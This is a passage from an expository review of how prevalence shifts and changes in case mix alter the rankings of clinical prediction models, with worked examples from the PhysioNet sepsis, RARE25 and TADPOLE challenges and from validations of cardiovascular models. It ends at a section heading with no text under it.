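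Discarding patients to change the class balance makes the scores noisier. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) describes an experiment on a dataset of emotion labels, in which 28.1% of the test cases were positive for the label under study. The experimenters trained one logistic regression and then removed negative cases to raise that share, with ten random draws at each level. AUROC should not depend on the share, but it moved by 0.025 over the whole range, and at 80% positives its standard deviation between draws reached 0.054. Reaching 80% means discarding about nine in ten of the negatives, so the AUROC there is calculated from very few negatives. A drift of a few hundredths in such an experiment is therefore not evidence that class balance affects AUROC.

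When a measure depends only on sensitivity, specificity and the progression rate, an evaluator can calculate the new scores directly, without drawing new samples. *An open-source, configurable machine learning pipeline for predicting blood culture outcomes* does this for positive rates from 5% to 15%, and its developers warn that the calculation does not replace external validation. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) does the same with constructed predictions, and its results match what the formulas in the previous section imply. Neither set of calculations can show how large the effects are for real networks on real medical images, where the predicted risks may already be badly calibrated.

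### Thirty medical imaging tasks

Godau and colleagues measured those effects in 2023 on 30 public image classification tasks, whose images included X-rays, MRI scans, endoscopy and microscopy. The datasets held 1,200 to 121,583 images in two to eight classes. For each task, they used 50% of the images for training, 10% for validation and calibration, and 10% for a development test set with equal numbers from every class. The remaining 30% stood in for a deployment cohort. They drew subsets from this 30% in which the largest class was 1 to 10 times as common as the smallest, in steps of 0.5.

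Calibration generally got worse as the deployment subset moved away from equal classes. Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides a network's raw outputs by one constant, was not enough. A correction that also used the expected class proportions at deployment kept the error close to zero up to a ratio of 10:1, even when the experimenters fed it slightly wrong proportions. (The section on checks before deployment covers such corrections.)

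They then tested two decision rules on the 24 two-class tasks. One picks the class with the higher predicted probability, which is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5. The other uses the threshold that scored best on the balanced development set. They compared both rules with the best threshold for each deployment subset. Thresholds tuned on the balanced set did worse than the best threshold at other class ratios. After the prevalence-aware correction, picking the more probable class gave the best attainable accuracy at every ratio, and its error rate was on average a quarter lower than without the correction. That rule was not the best for F1 or for the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures the correlation between predicted and actual classes.

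In the third experiment, Godau and colleagues measured how much a score on the development test set can differ from the score at deployment. The table gives the largest absolute difference they found on any task.

| Measure | Without recalibration | With recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| F1 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| MCC | 0.32 | 0.27 |

These are extremes, and a typical task moved less. In the accuracy row, recalibration more than doubles the difference, although it is supposed to help. A weak network may explain this. If a network has learned little and its scores are corrected for a 10:1 ratio, it will assign nearly every image to the common class. It is then right for 10 images in 11, an accuracy of 0.91, but for only half of the images in a balanced test set, a difference of 0.41. A large deviation in this table therefore means that the development score was a poor forecast,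 and the deployment score may well have been higher. Balanced accuracy and AUROC gave stable forecasts, as did expected cost when Godau and colleagues calculated it with the deployment proportions.

Godau and colleagues also looked at 53 papers, published between January 2020 and early March 2023, that used the same datasets. One mentioned recalibration. About three quarters did not report how predicted probabilities were turned into decisions, and the team assumes that most of these used the most probable class.

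These experiments provide no evidence about rankings, because Godau and colleagues trained all their networks with one fixed recipe and compared each network's scores on one class balance with its own scores on another. The closest result is that the threshold that is best on balanced images is no longer best at 10:1. The extended journal version, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), adds that class proportions can be estimated from the data themselves. Its abstract reports the same three effects on 30 tasks and mentions no comparison of rankings.

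Rankings by MCC, like rankings by accuracy, can reverse when prevalence changes. Of methods C and D from the previous section, C has the higher MCC at the hospital (0.61 to 0.60) and D has the higher MCC at the clinic (0.65 to 0.59). *Mind your prevalence!* warns that comparing measures like MCC across test sets with different prevalence can lead to wrong conclusions, and proposes recalculating MCC as if half the cases were positive. This has the same drawback as the fixed reference ratio described earlier, because it would rank D first everywhere, including at the hospital, where C has the higher ordinary MCC.

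### An F1 gain that came from the threshold

*LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (Langseth, Hellton and Hammer, 2026) shows how a changed class balance can make a method falsely appear to be the best. The study tested whether language models know enough medicine to improve a small regression. The baseline was a logistic regression with a penalty that pulls every coefficient towards zero. The alternatives pulled the coefficients towards values suggested by language models, averaged over 50 answers.

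One of their datasets follows Pima women and records who developed diabetes within five years. They trained on 316 women aged 29 or younger (21.2% developed diabetes) and tested on 372 older women (49.5%). At a threshold of 0.5, F1 was 0.647 for the main alternative and about 0.56 for the baseline, a gain of 0.089 (95% interval 0.039 to 0.143). On a heart disease dataset, where the rate rose from 45.9% to 53.0%, the gain was 0.048. All eight comparisons (four alternatives on two datasets) were statistically significant.

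Langseth and colleagues then set each model's threshold, including the baseline's, by cross-validation on the younger women only. This gave a threshold of 0.25 for every model, and 0.33 for every model on the heart data. None of the eight gains remained significant. The baseline's F1 on the diabetes data rose by 0.166, to 0.724. That increase was nearly twice the improvement credited to the language models, and one of the alternatives now scored below the baseline.

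The baseline's predicted risks help explain the gain. Most are low because the baseline learned from a group in which about one woman in five developed diabetes. If the older group differed only in its rate of diabetes, each woman's true odds would be higher than predicted by a factor of (0.495/0.505)/(0.212/0.788), or 3.6. A predicted risk of 22% would then correspond to a true risk of about 50%, and a predicted risk of 50% to a true risk of 78%. With the threshold at 0.5, the baseline doesn't flag women whose predicted risks fall between 22% and 50%, although each would be more likely than not to develop diabetes.

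A second model that predicts somewhat higher risks would put more women above 0.5. Half of this group develops diabetes, so many of the extra flags would be correct, and F1 would rise even if both models ranked the women identically. The comparison below is for the older group under a pure prevalence shift. It assumes that both models have an AUROC of 0.77 and normally distributed scores, and that the second model's predicted odds are always 1.5 times the first's.

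| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity at threshold 0.5 | 23% | 36% |
| False positive rate at threshold 0.5 | 4% | 8% |
| F1 at threshold 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| F1 at thresholds of 0.25 and 0.33 respectively | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The second model appears to lead by 0.14, but only because of the scale of its scores. With thresholds of 0.25 for the first model and 0.33 for the second, the two models flag the same women.

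Langseth and colleagues explain that their result arose because pulling coefficients towards non-zero values made the predicted probabilities more extreme, which happened to make 0.5 a more suitable threshold. The language models' suggestions did help on the heart data, where they cut log loss by more than 10% on average. Log loss needs no threshold and penalises confident wrong predictions most. But anyone who had chosen a model by F1 at 0.5 would have credited the suggestions with an advantage that the baseline could get just by changing its threshold.

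On the diabetes data, a threshold tuned on the younger women worked much better than 0.5. This is in some tension with Godau and colleagues' finding that tuned thresholds do not carry over to a new prevalence. The direction of the shift probably helped. F1 is usually highest at a low threshold when positive cases are rare, as they were among the younger women, and a rise in the rate also lowers the best threshold for uncorrected scores. Had the rate fallen, 0.25 might have been too low. Tuning every model in the same way still keeps the comparison fair, even when the resulting threshold is not the best one for the new cohort.

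The older women also differed from the younger ones in more than their rate of diabetes, so this experiment did not isolate the effect of class balance. The calculation above, which assumes that only the class balance changes, gives an F1 of 0.36 for a model like the baseline at 0.5, well below the baseline's actual 0.56. Part of the difference may be because the older women's measurements had already raised their predicted risks.

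### Which class balances to test

The choice of class balances in a resampling experiment can affect the result. In a non-medical example, *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) compares Jev, a commercial typed decision model, with a classifier trained for each task. Typed decision models return a probability for each option in a list that the user supplies. Iqbal and colleagues resampled the test data to 50 randomly drawn class distributions and measured how much each model's calibration error grew.

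On HateXplain, a set of posts sorted into three classes, Jev's error grew by 0.8 percentage points less than the classifier's, averaged over 50 class distributions. The 95% interval was 0.3 to 1.3 points in Jev's favour, but it accounts only for chance in the test posts, not for the choice of distributions. The difference had a standard deviation of 7.4 points across single distributions, so an average over 50 of them is uncertain by about a point. With five other sets of 50 distributions, Jev's error grew by 0.2 to 0.8 points more than the classifier's. Averaged over 2,000 distributions, the difference was zero.

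Iqbal and colleagues also found that drawing new test sets raised the measured calibration error by up to 1.4 points even when the class distribution stayed the same. They therefore compared each shifted sample with a resampled control that had the original distribution. Without this control, an evaluator could mistake a side effect of resampling for an effect of prevalence.

Choosing which class balances to test is easier with two classes, because only one number varies and an evaluator can show the whole plausible range, as Godau and colleagues did from 1:1 to 10:1. When patients are sorted into three classes, such as stable, slowly worsening and quickly worsening, many more mixtures are possible, and a test of only a few could favour either of the methods being compared.

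### What resampling leaves out

Resampling can support the claim that class balance caused a change in ranking, which a comparison of two real cohorts rarely can. But every resampled test set contains only the kinds of patients already in the pool. Resampling the hospital's data to a progression rate of 47% increases the share of progressors, but they are still the hospital's progressors. The clinic's progressors may have more advanced disease, its scanner may produce different images, and its doctors may treat earlier. Godau and colleagues also took their stand-in deployment images from the same datasets as their training images, and the last step of the workflow they recommend is validation on real data from the new site.

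Switching to a different dataset can change more than the class balance, as a study of heart-sound recordings suggests. *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification* tested several models on two outside datasets, one with 20.5% abnormal recordings and one with 80.0%. On the first, choosing a new threshold changed very little, and EfficientNet-B0 had the highest average precision (a measure close to AUPRC), at 0.412. On the second, EfficientNet-B0 scored 0.783, below the 0.800 expected from a random ordering, while another model, PCG-MambaConformer, reached 0.996. These scores are hard to compare between datasets because the class balances differ. But EfficientNet-B0's AUROC on the second dataset was also near chance, so the recordings or the people in them must have differed too.

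Adjusting the class balance can still help with real cohorts, because it shows how much difference would remain if the rates were equal. Flores and colleagues did this with predictions of in-hospital death among intensive-care patients. They attribute the gap in raw accuracy between African American and Caucasian patients to the two groups' different death rates. At equal death rates, the predictions were consistently less accurate for the African American patients. About 10% of patients died and about 10% were African American, so the example is small, and Flores and colleagues do not generalise from it.

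## Competitions scored on hidden patient cohorts

Competitions can test methods on new kinds of patients, which resampling cannot do, and they cover many more methods than most comparisons of two real cohorts. The organisers collect data from patients no entrant has seen and score dozens of finished methods on it in the same way. If some of those patients come from a hospital that supplied no training data, the organisers can check whether the methods rank in the same order there.

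### The 2019 PhysioNet sepsis challenge

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that can cause organs to fail, and delays in giving antibiotics appear to increase deaths. The 2019 PhysioNet challenge, one of a yearly series of open competitions on medical data, asked teams to predict sepsis in intensive care at least six hours ahead. The organisers, Reyna, Josef and colleagues, describe the data in *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data* (2020). The records came from three American hospital systems: Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center (A), Emory University Hospital (B) and a third that remains unidentified (C). Teams received the records of 40,336 patients from A and B, with up to 40 variables for each hour of a stay. The organisers kept the records of more than 22,000 other patients from all three hospitals hidden, and released no training data from C.

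Each method had to either raise or withhold an alarm for every hour of every stay. In the official phase, from April to August 2019, each team could submit up to ten scored entries and see how each one did on hidden patients from A. Each team then nominated one entry, which the organisers ran once on the full hidden data. Of 104 teams, 88 had an algorithm that ran successfully.

The organisers designed their own measure, the utility score, because AUROC gives no credit for early warning. An alarm for a patient who develops sepsis earns points if it comes between 12 hours before onset and 3 hours after, and earns most at 6 hours before. Alarms that come earlier than that cost a little, as do alarms for patients who never develop sepsis. Silence costs nothing until 6 hours before onset, and then costs more and more. The organisers add up the points and rescale the total:

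normalised utility = (method's total − total for never raising an alarm) / (best possible total − total for never raising an alarm)

A perfect method scores 1, and a method that never raises an alert scores 0. Under the organisers' weighting of errors, a method with a negative score is worse than no method.

Reyna and colleagues then compared the algorithms' rankings across hospitals. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

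| Hospitals compared | Ranked by AUROC | Ranked by utility |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.973 | 0.949 |
| A and C | 0.938 | −0.033 |
| B and C | 0.947 | 0.013 |

Entries' AUROC ranking at A predicted their AUROC ranking at C well, but their utility ranking at A did not predict their utility ranking at C. These figures cover all entries, from excellent to nearly useless, so a correlation of 0.94 could still hide many changes in rank among the top ten, from which a hospital would choose.

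*Voting of predictive models for clinical outcomes* (Reyna and Clifford, 2020), a later analysis by two of the organisers, gives the individual scores. Three of the 88 algorithms scored below zero at hospital A, compared with 74 at hospital C, including all of the top five. The table shows a few of the entries.

| Algorithm | Training patients, A | Hidden patients, A | Hidden patients, B | Hidden patients, C |
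|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can I get your signature? (winner) | 0.541 | 0.433 | 0.434 | −0.123 |
| RadAsadi | 0.424 | 0.382 | 0.335 | 0.048 |
| Leicester Fox | 0.821 | 0.288 | 0.239 | 0.014 |
| CIS2216 | 0.176 | 0.156 | 0.136 | 0.193 |
| Organisers' example | 0.241 | 0.220 | 0.099 | 0.044 |

Leicester Fox had the highest score on hospital A's training patients, but its score fell by about two thirds on A's hidden patients because it had fitted chance patterns in the training data. The winner's score fell much less on new patients from A, but at hospital C it did worse than the simple regression the organisers had supplied as an example. CIS2216 had the highest score at hospital C but mediocre scores at A and B.

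The winner came first despite failing at hospital C because the final ranking pooled all the hidden patients, and the published scores imply that C supplied only about 13% of the attainable points. The ranking alone did not show that, at the one hospital new to it, the winner did worse than a model that never raised an alarm.

### How thresholds could produce this pattern

Unlike AUROC, utility depends on which hours have risk scores above the alarm threshold, and each team had set its threshold using data from A and B. If every risk score at C were somewhat higher than at A, the order of the cases and the AUROC would stay the same, but every method would raise more alarms.

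The effect on utility is easier to see if the score is split into two parts. Let s be the share of the attainable points that a method earns on patients with sepsis. Let f be the average penalty for false alarms per patient without sepsis, as a fraction of the points attainable on one patient with it. With a sepsis rate of π,

normalised utility = s − f × (1 − π)/π

Suppose that an alarm-prone method has s = 0.70 and f = 0.02, and a cautious one has s = 0.40 and f = 0.004. (These numbers are invented, but the first two sepsis rates below are the real ones for A and B.)

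| Setting | Alarm-prone method | Cautious method |
|---|---|---|
| 8.8% have sepsis | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| 5.7% have sepsis | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| 2.4% have sepsis | −0.11 | 0.24 |
| 5.7% have sepsis, and f is 2.5 times as high | −0.13 | 0.23 |

The alarm-prone method scores higher at both training hospitals, but its utility falls below zero at the third. This happens if sepsis is rarer there, or if sepsis is no rarer but patients without it set off more alarms. The last two rows are almost the same, so a hospital could not tell from utility scores alone which had happened.

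Other results fit this account. AUROC and utility ranks agreed fairly well within A (0.791) and B (0.839), but hardly at all within C (0.054). A method's utility rank at C therefore had little to do with how well it ordered the cases, and may have depended mainly on how readily it raised alarms. Reyna and colleagues also report that methods did badly on the hidden hospital, particularly if they had learned local habits of data collection. A method might learn to treat a certain blood test as a warning sign because doctors at A and B order it when they are worried. If doctors at C order it routinely, the method will raise false alarms.

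Reyna and Clifford's analysis offers some further support. They combined the algorithms by vote, choosing the voters on the training data. For A and B, the combined method raised an alarm when a majority of the voters did. For C, they required all but one to agree, because they expected the algorithms to do worse at a new hospital and saw that the algorithms' alarms there were unusually similar. They chose this rule without using the utility scores from C. The combined method modestly outperformed the individual algorithms at all three hospitals. A stricter voting rule works much like a higher threshold, so its success at C suggests that the algorithms had been raising too many alarms there. But the gain at C could be due to either voting itself or the stricter rule, since the two were introduced together.

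A more direct test would re-tune each algorithm's threshold on some of C's patients, then compare the utility ranks on the rest. If the ranking at C then resembled the ranking at A, thresholds would be the main explanation. Hospitals that use the score on their own data can do this tuning. *Early prediction of onset of sepsis in Clinical Setting* (2024), for instance, tried a range of thresholds and chose 0.3, which gave a normalised utility of 0.494. The 2019 teams could not tune their thresholds for C because they had no data from it.

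### What the sepsis rates can explain

In the manuscript version of the challenge paper, Reyna, Josef and colleagues (2019) report sepsis rates in the training data of 8.8% at hospital A (1,790 of 20,336 patients) and 5.7% at hospital B (1,142 of 20,000). Their table leaves out hospital C. C's 13% share of the attainable points suggests that it had roughly 13% of the hidden patients with sepsis, because attainable points come only from those patients. C's sepsis rate can't be calculated without its total number of patients.

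The comparison between hospitals A and B shows that a lower sepsis rate need not change the ranking. Sepsis was about a third less common at B, yet the utility ranks at the two hospitals correlated at 0.949. If only prevalence had differed, every method that raised false alarms would have scored lower at B than at A. The winner scored the same at both, so something else about B must have made up for the lower rate. The teams also had training data from both hospitals, so they could choose a threshold that worked tolerably well at each.

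Even if the rate for C were published, it would not be enough to explain the reversal. The three hospitals used different record systems and may have had different patients and care practices. Most variables individually had similar distributions at all three, but Reyna and Clifford warn that combinations of variables could still differ so much that no algorithm trained on A and B could be expected to work at C. They also dismiss the weaker algorithms that maintained their performance at C as inadequate in general. This seems fair for CIS2216, because its score of 0.193 was the highest at C but less than half the winner's score at A.

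The challenge is therefore strong evidence that a ranking by a threshold-based score can change drastically at a new hospital, but it provides only weak evidence about how much of that change was due to the sepsis rate.

### RARE25: the same images at two class balances

A competition on early cancer of the oesophagus comes closer to isolating class balance. In Barrett's oesophagus, acid reflux has altered the lining of the lower oesophagus, and well under 1% of patients develop cancer each year. Doctors regularly inspect the lining with an endoscope to catch early cancerous changes (neoplasia) while they can still remove them. Teams in the RARE25 challenge built software to recognise existing neoplasia in a single endoscopic image, not to forecast it. Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, report the results of the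 11 teams, from seven countries, that completed the challenge.

| Dataset | Images | With neoplasia | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training set | 3,095 | 158 | 5.1% |
| Hidden validation set | 1,143 | 103 | 9.0% |
| Hidden test set | 26,408 | 3,232 | 12.2% |
| Test set after resampling | about 23,400 | about 232 | 1.0% |

The organisers considered one neoplasia image per 100 normal ones realistic for routine surveillance, but the test set had a much higher proportion of neoplasia images. They therefore scored every method on both the whole test set and 1,000 resampled versions of it. Each version kept all 23,176 normal images and added one randomly drawn neoplasia image for every 100 of them. The official ranking used positive predictive value (PPV) at 90% sensitivity.

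| Measure | Best on the whole test set | Best median at 100 to 1 | How often teams ranked first at 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV at 90% sensitivity | IMSY, 0.320 | IMSY, 0.035 | IMSY 60.0%, UT 30.0%, Jmees-inc 6.9% |
| AUPRC | IMSY, 0.822 | UT, 0.532 | UT 58.0%, MEDAI 40.2%, agaldran 1.4% |

IMSY ranked first by AUROC in 60.4% of the resampled sets, UT in 33.5% and Jmees-inc in 3.1%. IMSY's AUROC on the whole test set was 0.920.

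IMSY's PPV fell from 32% to 3.5% almost entirely because neoplasia was rarer, rather than because the method became worse at recognising it. On the whole test set, it caught about 2,909 neoplasia images, so a PPV of 32% means it must have flagged about 6,180 normal images, or 27% of them. In a set with 232 neoplasia images, it would catch about 209 and still flag the same 6,180 normal ones, giving a PPV of 3.3%. An endoscopist would still see nearly 30 false alarms for each true one, and no team did better.

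The PPV from flagging every image also changes with class balance, and on the whole test set it would be 12.2%. Jaspers and colleagues report that the winner's PPV on that set was 52% higher than the fifth-ranked team's, which was 50% higher than the tenth-ranked team's. That puts the tenth team's PPV at about 14%, hardly better than flagging every image.

Class balance reversed the AUPRC ranking. IMSY had the highest AUPRC when 12.2% of images showed neoplasia, and UT had the highest median when 1% did, although the models' outputs were fixed and all the images came from the same pool. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because IMSY ranked first on AUPRC in fewer than one in 200 of the resampled sets. As the theory section explained, this kind of reversal can happen when two precision-recall curves cross. The percentages in the table overstate how certain the order is, because every resampled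 set contained the same normal images and the procedure treated images as independent although several could come from one patient.

The ranking by PPV at a fixed sensitivity, by contrast, cannot reverse under a pure prevalence shift, and IMSY ranked first on this metric at both ratios. It still lost first place in 40% of the resampled sets. Each set has only about 232 neoplasia images, and the threshold needed to catch 90% of them depends on which images the set includes.

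### Why recalibration could not win RARE25

All three RARE25 measures depend only on the order of a method's scores. This includes PPV at 90% sensitivity, because the organisers set its threshold using the test labels, moving down each method's own ranking until they had caught 90% of the neoplasia. Recalibrating a single model therefore cannot change any of the three measures, as long as higher scores stay higher.

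The rankings depend only on how each system orders the images, and some of the steps the teams describe cannot change that order. IMSY averaged 40 networks, which can change the order, then adjusted the combined output for the expected ratio of 1 to 100, which cannot. The adjustment therefore did not help IMSY win. MEDAI reported its best AUROC, 0.893, after adding Platt scaling, which passes a model's scores through a fitted S-shaped curve. That step also preserves order, so any real gain in AUROC must have come from something else. Jaspers and colleagues list calibration among the features of the leading systems, but their rankings provide no evidence for or against it.

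RARE25 thus does not test the choice of threshold, which may be what made the sepsis algorithms fail. A hospital that installed IMSY's software would have to choose a threshold before knowing which images showed neoplasia, and could easily end up with a sensitivity of 80% or 97% instead of 90%. A method that ranked first in the competition might then miss more cancers or raise more false alarms than one that ranked third.

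### Large falls from cross-validation

Several RARE25 teams did much worse on hidden images than in their own tests. UT's AUROC averaged 0.946 in five-fold cross-validation on the training set but fell to 0.771 on a separate development set. Its PPV at 90% sensitivity on that set was 1.1%, about what flagging every image would give with 100 negative images for every positive one. Class balance doesn't affect AUROC, so the images must have been harder or different. The training images came from two Dutch centres and the hidden ones from twelve. Removing patients' details had also left compression marks on some training images but not on the test images.

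UT still finished as one of the two leading teams, with an AUROC only about 0.3% below IMSY's in the resampled test sets. Its final entry may have differed from the version that scored 0.771, or the development images may have been unusually hard for everyone. In the development phase, another team, sk, reported an AUROC of 0.832, and ReMIC reported 0.78. A method can keep its rank despite a large fall in score if its rivals' scores fall as much.

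Jmees-inc had a higher cross-validated AUROC, 0.990, but ranked first on AUROC in only 3.1% of the resampled test sets. The team had pretrained its networks on other public endoscopy images and suspects that some of these were also in the RARE25 training set. If so, its cross-validation tested the networks on some images already used to pretrain them.

### TADPOLE: forecasting Alzheimer's disease

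Teams in the TADPOLE challenge forecast disease progression using data from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a long-running study of ageing and dementia. They predicted each person's diagnosis for every month of the next five years, as normal, mildly impaired or probable Alzheimer's disease. They also predicted a cognitive test score and the volume of the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces that enlarge as the brain shrinks. Marinescu, Oxtoby and colleagues (2020), in *The Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Of Longitudinal Evolution (TADPOLE) Challenge*, scored 92 algorithms from 33 teams on 219 people whose test visits took place after the forecast deadline, so nobody could have tuned a method to the results.

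The progression rate was nearly the same in TADPOLE's training and test data, so the competition can't show how a different rate would affect the ranking. According to TADPOLE's *Results (July 2019)* (2019), 135 of the 1,667 people in the training data (8.1%) moved to a worse diagnosis within 1.4 years, the length of the test period. In the later test data, 18 of 219 (8.2%) did. Excluding people who already had Alzheimer's disease, the rates were 10.0% and about 9.3%. The people in the test data were older. Among those with mild impairment, the mean age was 79, compared with 73 in the training data.

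It does show how changing the inputs can affect the ranking. Teams could make forecasts from each person's full history of visits, scans and tests, or from a limited set of measurements from the latest visit alone, which is closer to the data available when selecting patients for a clinical trial. The people and their outcomes were the same either way. Marinescu and colleagues ranked the diagnosis forecasts by a three-class version of AUROC, which averages over pairs of diagnoses. Across the 36 entries with scores on both sets of inputs, the two rankings correlate at about 0.66.

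Some entries scored about the same with the full history as with only the latest visit. GlassFrog-Average, for example, scored 0.902 and 0.897. Others changed much more. EMC1-Std fell from 0.898 to 0.705, and IBM-OZ-Res rose from 18th place to first. Rocket rose from 0.680 to 0.865 despite having less information, so its forecasts from the full history probably had a fault, or the team used a different method for each. An entry did not necessarily use the same algorithm in both cases. Three entries from the team BGU had different scores with the full history but identical scores without it. Frog, which won with the full history (0.931), has no score for the latest visit alone. Its win therefore tells a clinic without past scans little, even if the clinic's patients progress at the same rate as TADPOLE's.

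More than 90% of the people in the test data kept their diagnosis, which helped one of the organisers' benchmarks, a forecast that repeated each person's last diagnosis. It tied for 44th place by three-class AUROC among the forecasts from the full history, but only 15 entries beat its balanced accuracy of 0.792. The earlier baseline of predicting "stable" for every patient benefits from a low progression rate in the same way.

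## Validation of risk models in new patient populations

Progressors at a new hospital may be at a different stage of disease or worsen at a different speed, and resampling cannot reproduce these differences. They can change a method's sensitivity even if its software and threshold stay the same.

### When sensitivity changes with the patients

Suppose some progressors worsen fast and others slowly. Method E catches 90% of the fast progressors and 50% of the slow ones. Method F catches 75% of both. If w is the share of progressors who worsen fast, then

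sensitivity = w × sensitivity for fast progressors + (1 − w) × sensitivity for slow progressors

At a hospital where 80% of progressors are fast, method E has a sensitivity of 0.82 and method F has 0.75. At a clinic where only 40% are fast, E's sensitivity falls to 0.66 and F's stays at 0.75. The two methods tie when 62.5% of progressors are fast.

If both methods have a specificity of 80% at both sites, their accuracies are as follows.

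| | Method E | Method F |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital (27% progress, 80% of them fast) | 80.5% | 78.7% |
| Clinic, predicted from the hospital's sensitivities | 80.9% | 77.7% |
| Clinic, actual (47% progress, 40% of them fast) | 73.4% | 77.7% |

The formula for a pure prevalence shift predicts that E will lead by about 3 percentage points at the clinic, but E trails by about 4. Balanced accuracy and PPV also reverse, which a change in the progression rate alone could not cause. AUROC can reverse too, because it is a weighted average of its values for fast and slow progressors. If E has an AUROC of 0.90 for fast progressors and 0.70 for slow ones, and F has 0.83 for both, E leads 0.86 to 0.83 at the hospital and trails 0.78 to 0.83 at the clinic.

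Longer follow-up can have this effect without any change in who enrols. In the earlier example with a constant yearly risk, if "fast" means progressing within three years, all progressors in a three-year study are fast, but only about 58% (27 of every 47) are fast in a six-year study. E's sensitivity would be 0.90 in the first study and 0.73 in the second, just below F's.

A clinic can anticipate a change in which method ranks first if the developers report each method's sensitivity separately for each stage of disease at the first visit. The clinic can then recalculate each method's average sensitivity, weighted by its own mix of stages. Stage is useful for this because it is recorded at the first visit, before anyone knows which patients will worsen quickly.

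Case mix also affects AUROC because patients' risks vary more in some cohorts than in others. Suppose half of a cohort has a 10% risk of progressing and half has a 50% risk. A model that assigns these risks correctly has an AUROC of 0.74. In a second cohort, the two halves have risks of 20% and 40%, again correctly assigned. The progression rate is still 30% and calibration is still perfect, but the AUROC is 0.62 because the patients' risks are closer together, which makes the patients harder to rank.

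### Heart disease models tested on trial patients

*Using Different Data Sets to Test How Well Clinical Prediction Models Work*, a report from Tufts Medical Center in Boston, describes an unusually large test of how published models perform on new patients. The researchers started with a registry of 1,382 models that predict outcomes in cardiovascular disease, 58% of which had never been externally validated. They tested 108 of these models on patient records from clinical trials, in 158 pairings of a model with a dataset.

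One study measured the loss of discrimination as a share of a model's advantage over guessing, which has an AUROC of 0.50, so a fall from 0.80 to 0.65 counts as a 50% loss. Clinicians judged how closely each trial's patients resembled those used to build the model, based on factors such as entry criteria, treatments and time period. The median loss was 30% in 57 related datasets and 55% in 101 distantly related ones.

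To separate the effect of case mix, the team calculated the AUROC that each model would have had on the trial patients if all its predicted risks had been correct. This benchmark depends only on how spread out the predictions are. The median loss relative to this benchmark was 11% in related datasets and 33% in distantly related ones. Much of the apparent failure therefore came from testing on patients who were more alike, as trial patients often are because of strict entry criteria.

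The importance of case mix varied by condition. The losses below come from the validations for which the developers had reported an AUROC.

| Models for | Validations | Median loss of discrimination | Source of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute coronary syndrome (heart attack and unstable angina) | 28 | 24% | Almost all narrower case mix |
| Acute heart failure | 14 | 40% | Mostly narrower case mix |
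| Chronic heart failure | 28 | 55% | Narrower case mix and model error |
| First heart or circulatory disease | 88 | 60% | About half from each |

In another estimate, case mix explains a smaller share of the drop in performance. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues describe a validation of 104 cardiovascular models in which the median AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.64. Adjusting for case mix raised it only to 0.68, recovering a third of the loss.

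Models also lost different amounts of discrimination on new patients, which can change which model ranks first. In the published validations that the Tufts team reviewed, discrimination, measured as AUROC above 0.5, fell by a median of 0.9% for models built with sound methods and 12% for those with at least one serious flaw, such as too few events for the number of predictors. With these median losses, a flawed model with a published AUROC of 0.80 would score about 0.764 on new patients, while a sound one with a published AUROC of 0.77 would score about 0.768. The comparison is rough because only 20 of the 556 models checked were free of such flaws.

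### Harm at some thresholds

The Tufts team could calculate net benefit for 132 of their validations, and did so at three decision thresholds: the outcome rate in the dataset, half that rate and twice that rate. They called a model harmful at a threshold if using it gave a lower net benefit than the better of treating everyone or treating no one. The model was beneficial or neutral at all three thresholds in only 22 of the 132 validations (17%).

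Most of the harm occurred at thresholds far from the average risk. Among models predicting a first heart or circulatory disease, 8% were harmful when the threshold equalled the outcome rate, 66% at half the rate and 50% at twice the rate. Even a rough model can move patients to the correct side of a threshold close to the average risk. When the threshold is far below the average, treating everyone is already a good policy, and a model improves on it only by reliably identifying the few patients at very low risk.

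In the running example, the hospital's threshold of 25% is close to its progression rate of 27%, but about half the clinic's rate of 47%. If the clinic adopts this threshold, a method that was useful at the hospital could be worse than flagging every patient at the clinic.

Poor calibration contributed to the harm. The typical error in a predicted risk was half the average risk, and it was no smaller in related datasets than in distantly related ones. Discrimination also mattered, since half of the validations with an AUROC of at least 0.7 were harmless at all three thresholds, compared with 9% of the rest. However, the thresholds were arbitrary, and a hospital that uses only one can ignore harm at the other two.

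### How much one model's AUROC varies

The Tufts registry also shows that a single validation of a model is weak evidence of how it will perform at the next hospital. *Instability of the AUROC of Clinical Prediction Models* (Van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,603 published validations of 469 models in the registry. It separated chance variation in AUROC, which shrinks in larger samples, from real differences between settings. The standard deviation of the real differences, τ, averaged 0.055 across models.

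If a model's AUROC varies between settings with a standard deviation (τ) of 0.05, and its average AUROC is known exactly, then its AUROC in a new setting will fall within about 0.10 (1.96 × 0.05) of that average 95% of the time. More validations make the average more certain but cannot narrow this range. For a model that averages 0.75, the range at the next hospital is 0.65 to 0.85.

The preprint *Empirical Evidence That There Is No Such Thing As A Validated Prediction Model* (2024) gives the example of CRUSADE, a model for patients with angina. Its first external validation found an AUROC of 0.82 (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.87). After nine validations, the pooled estimate was 0.69, and the interval for the AUROC in a new setting ran from 0.50 (no better than guessing) to 0.89. Half of the 469 models in the preprint had only one validation, which leaves many hospitals knowing no more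 about a model than CRUSADE's users knew after its first.

Figures from Van Leeuwen and colleagues, who did not study rankings, allow a rough calculation of how often the weaker of two models would rank first. If the models have average AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.77, τ is 0.05 for each, and their results vary independently between settings, the weaker model will have the higher AUROC in about one new setting in three. In practice, patients who are hard for one model to rank are often hard for the other. With a correlation of 0.8 between the two models' deviations, the weaker model has the higher AUROC in about one setting in six. Published AUROCs from different hospitals are therefore a poor basis for choosing between models, and testing both on the same patients is much more informative.

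### Knee osteoarthritis: from OAI to MOST

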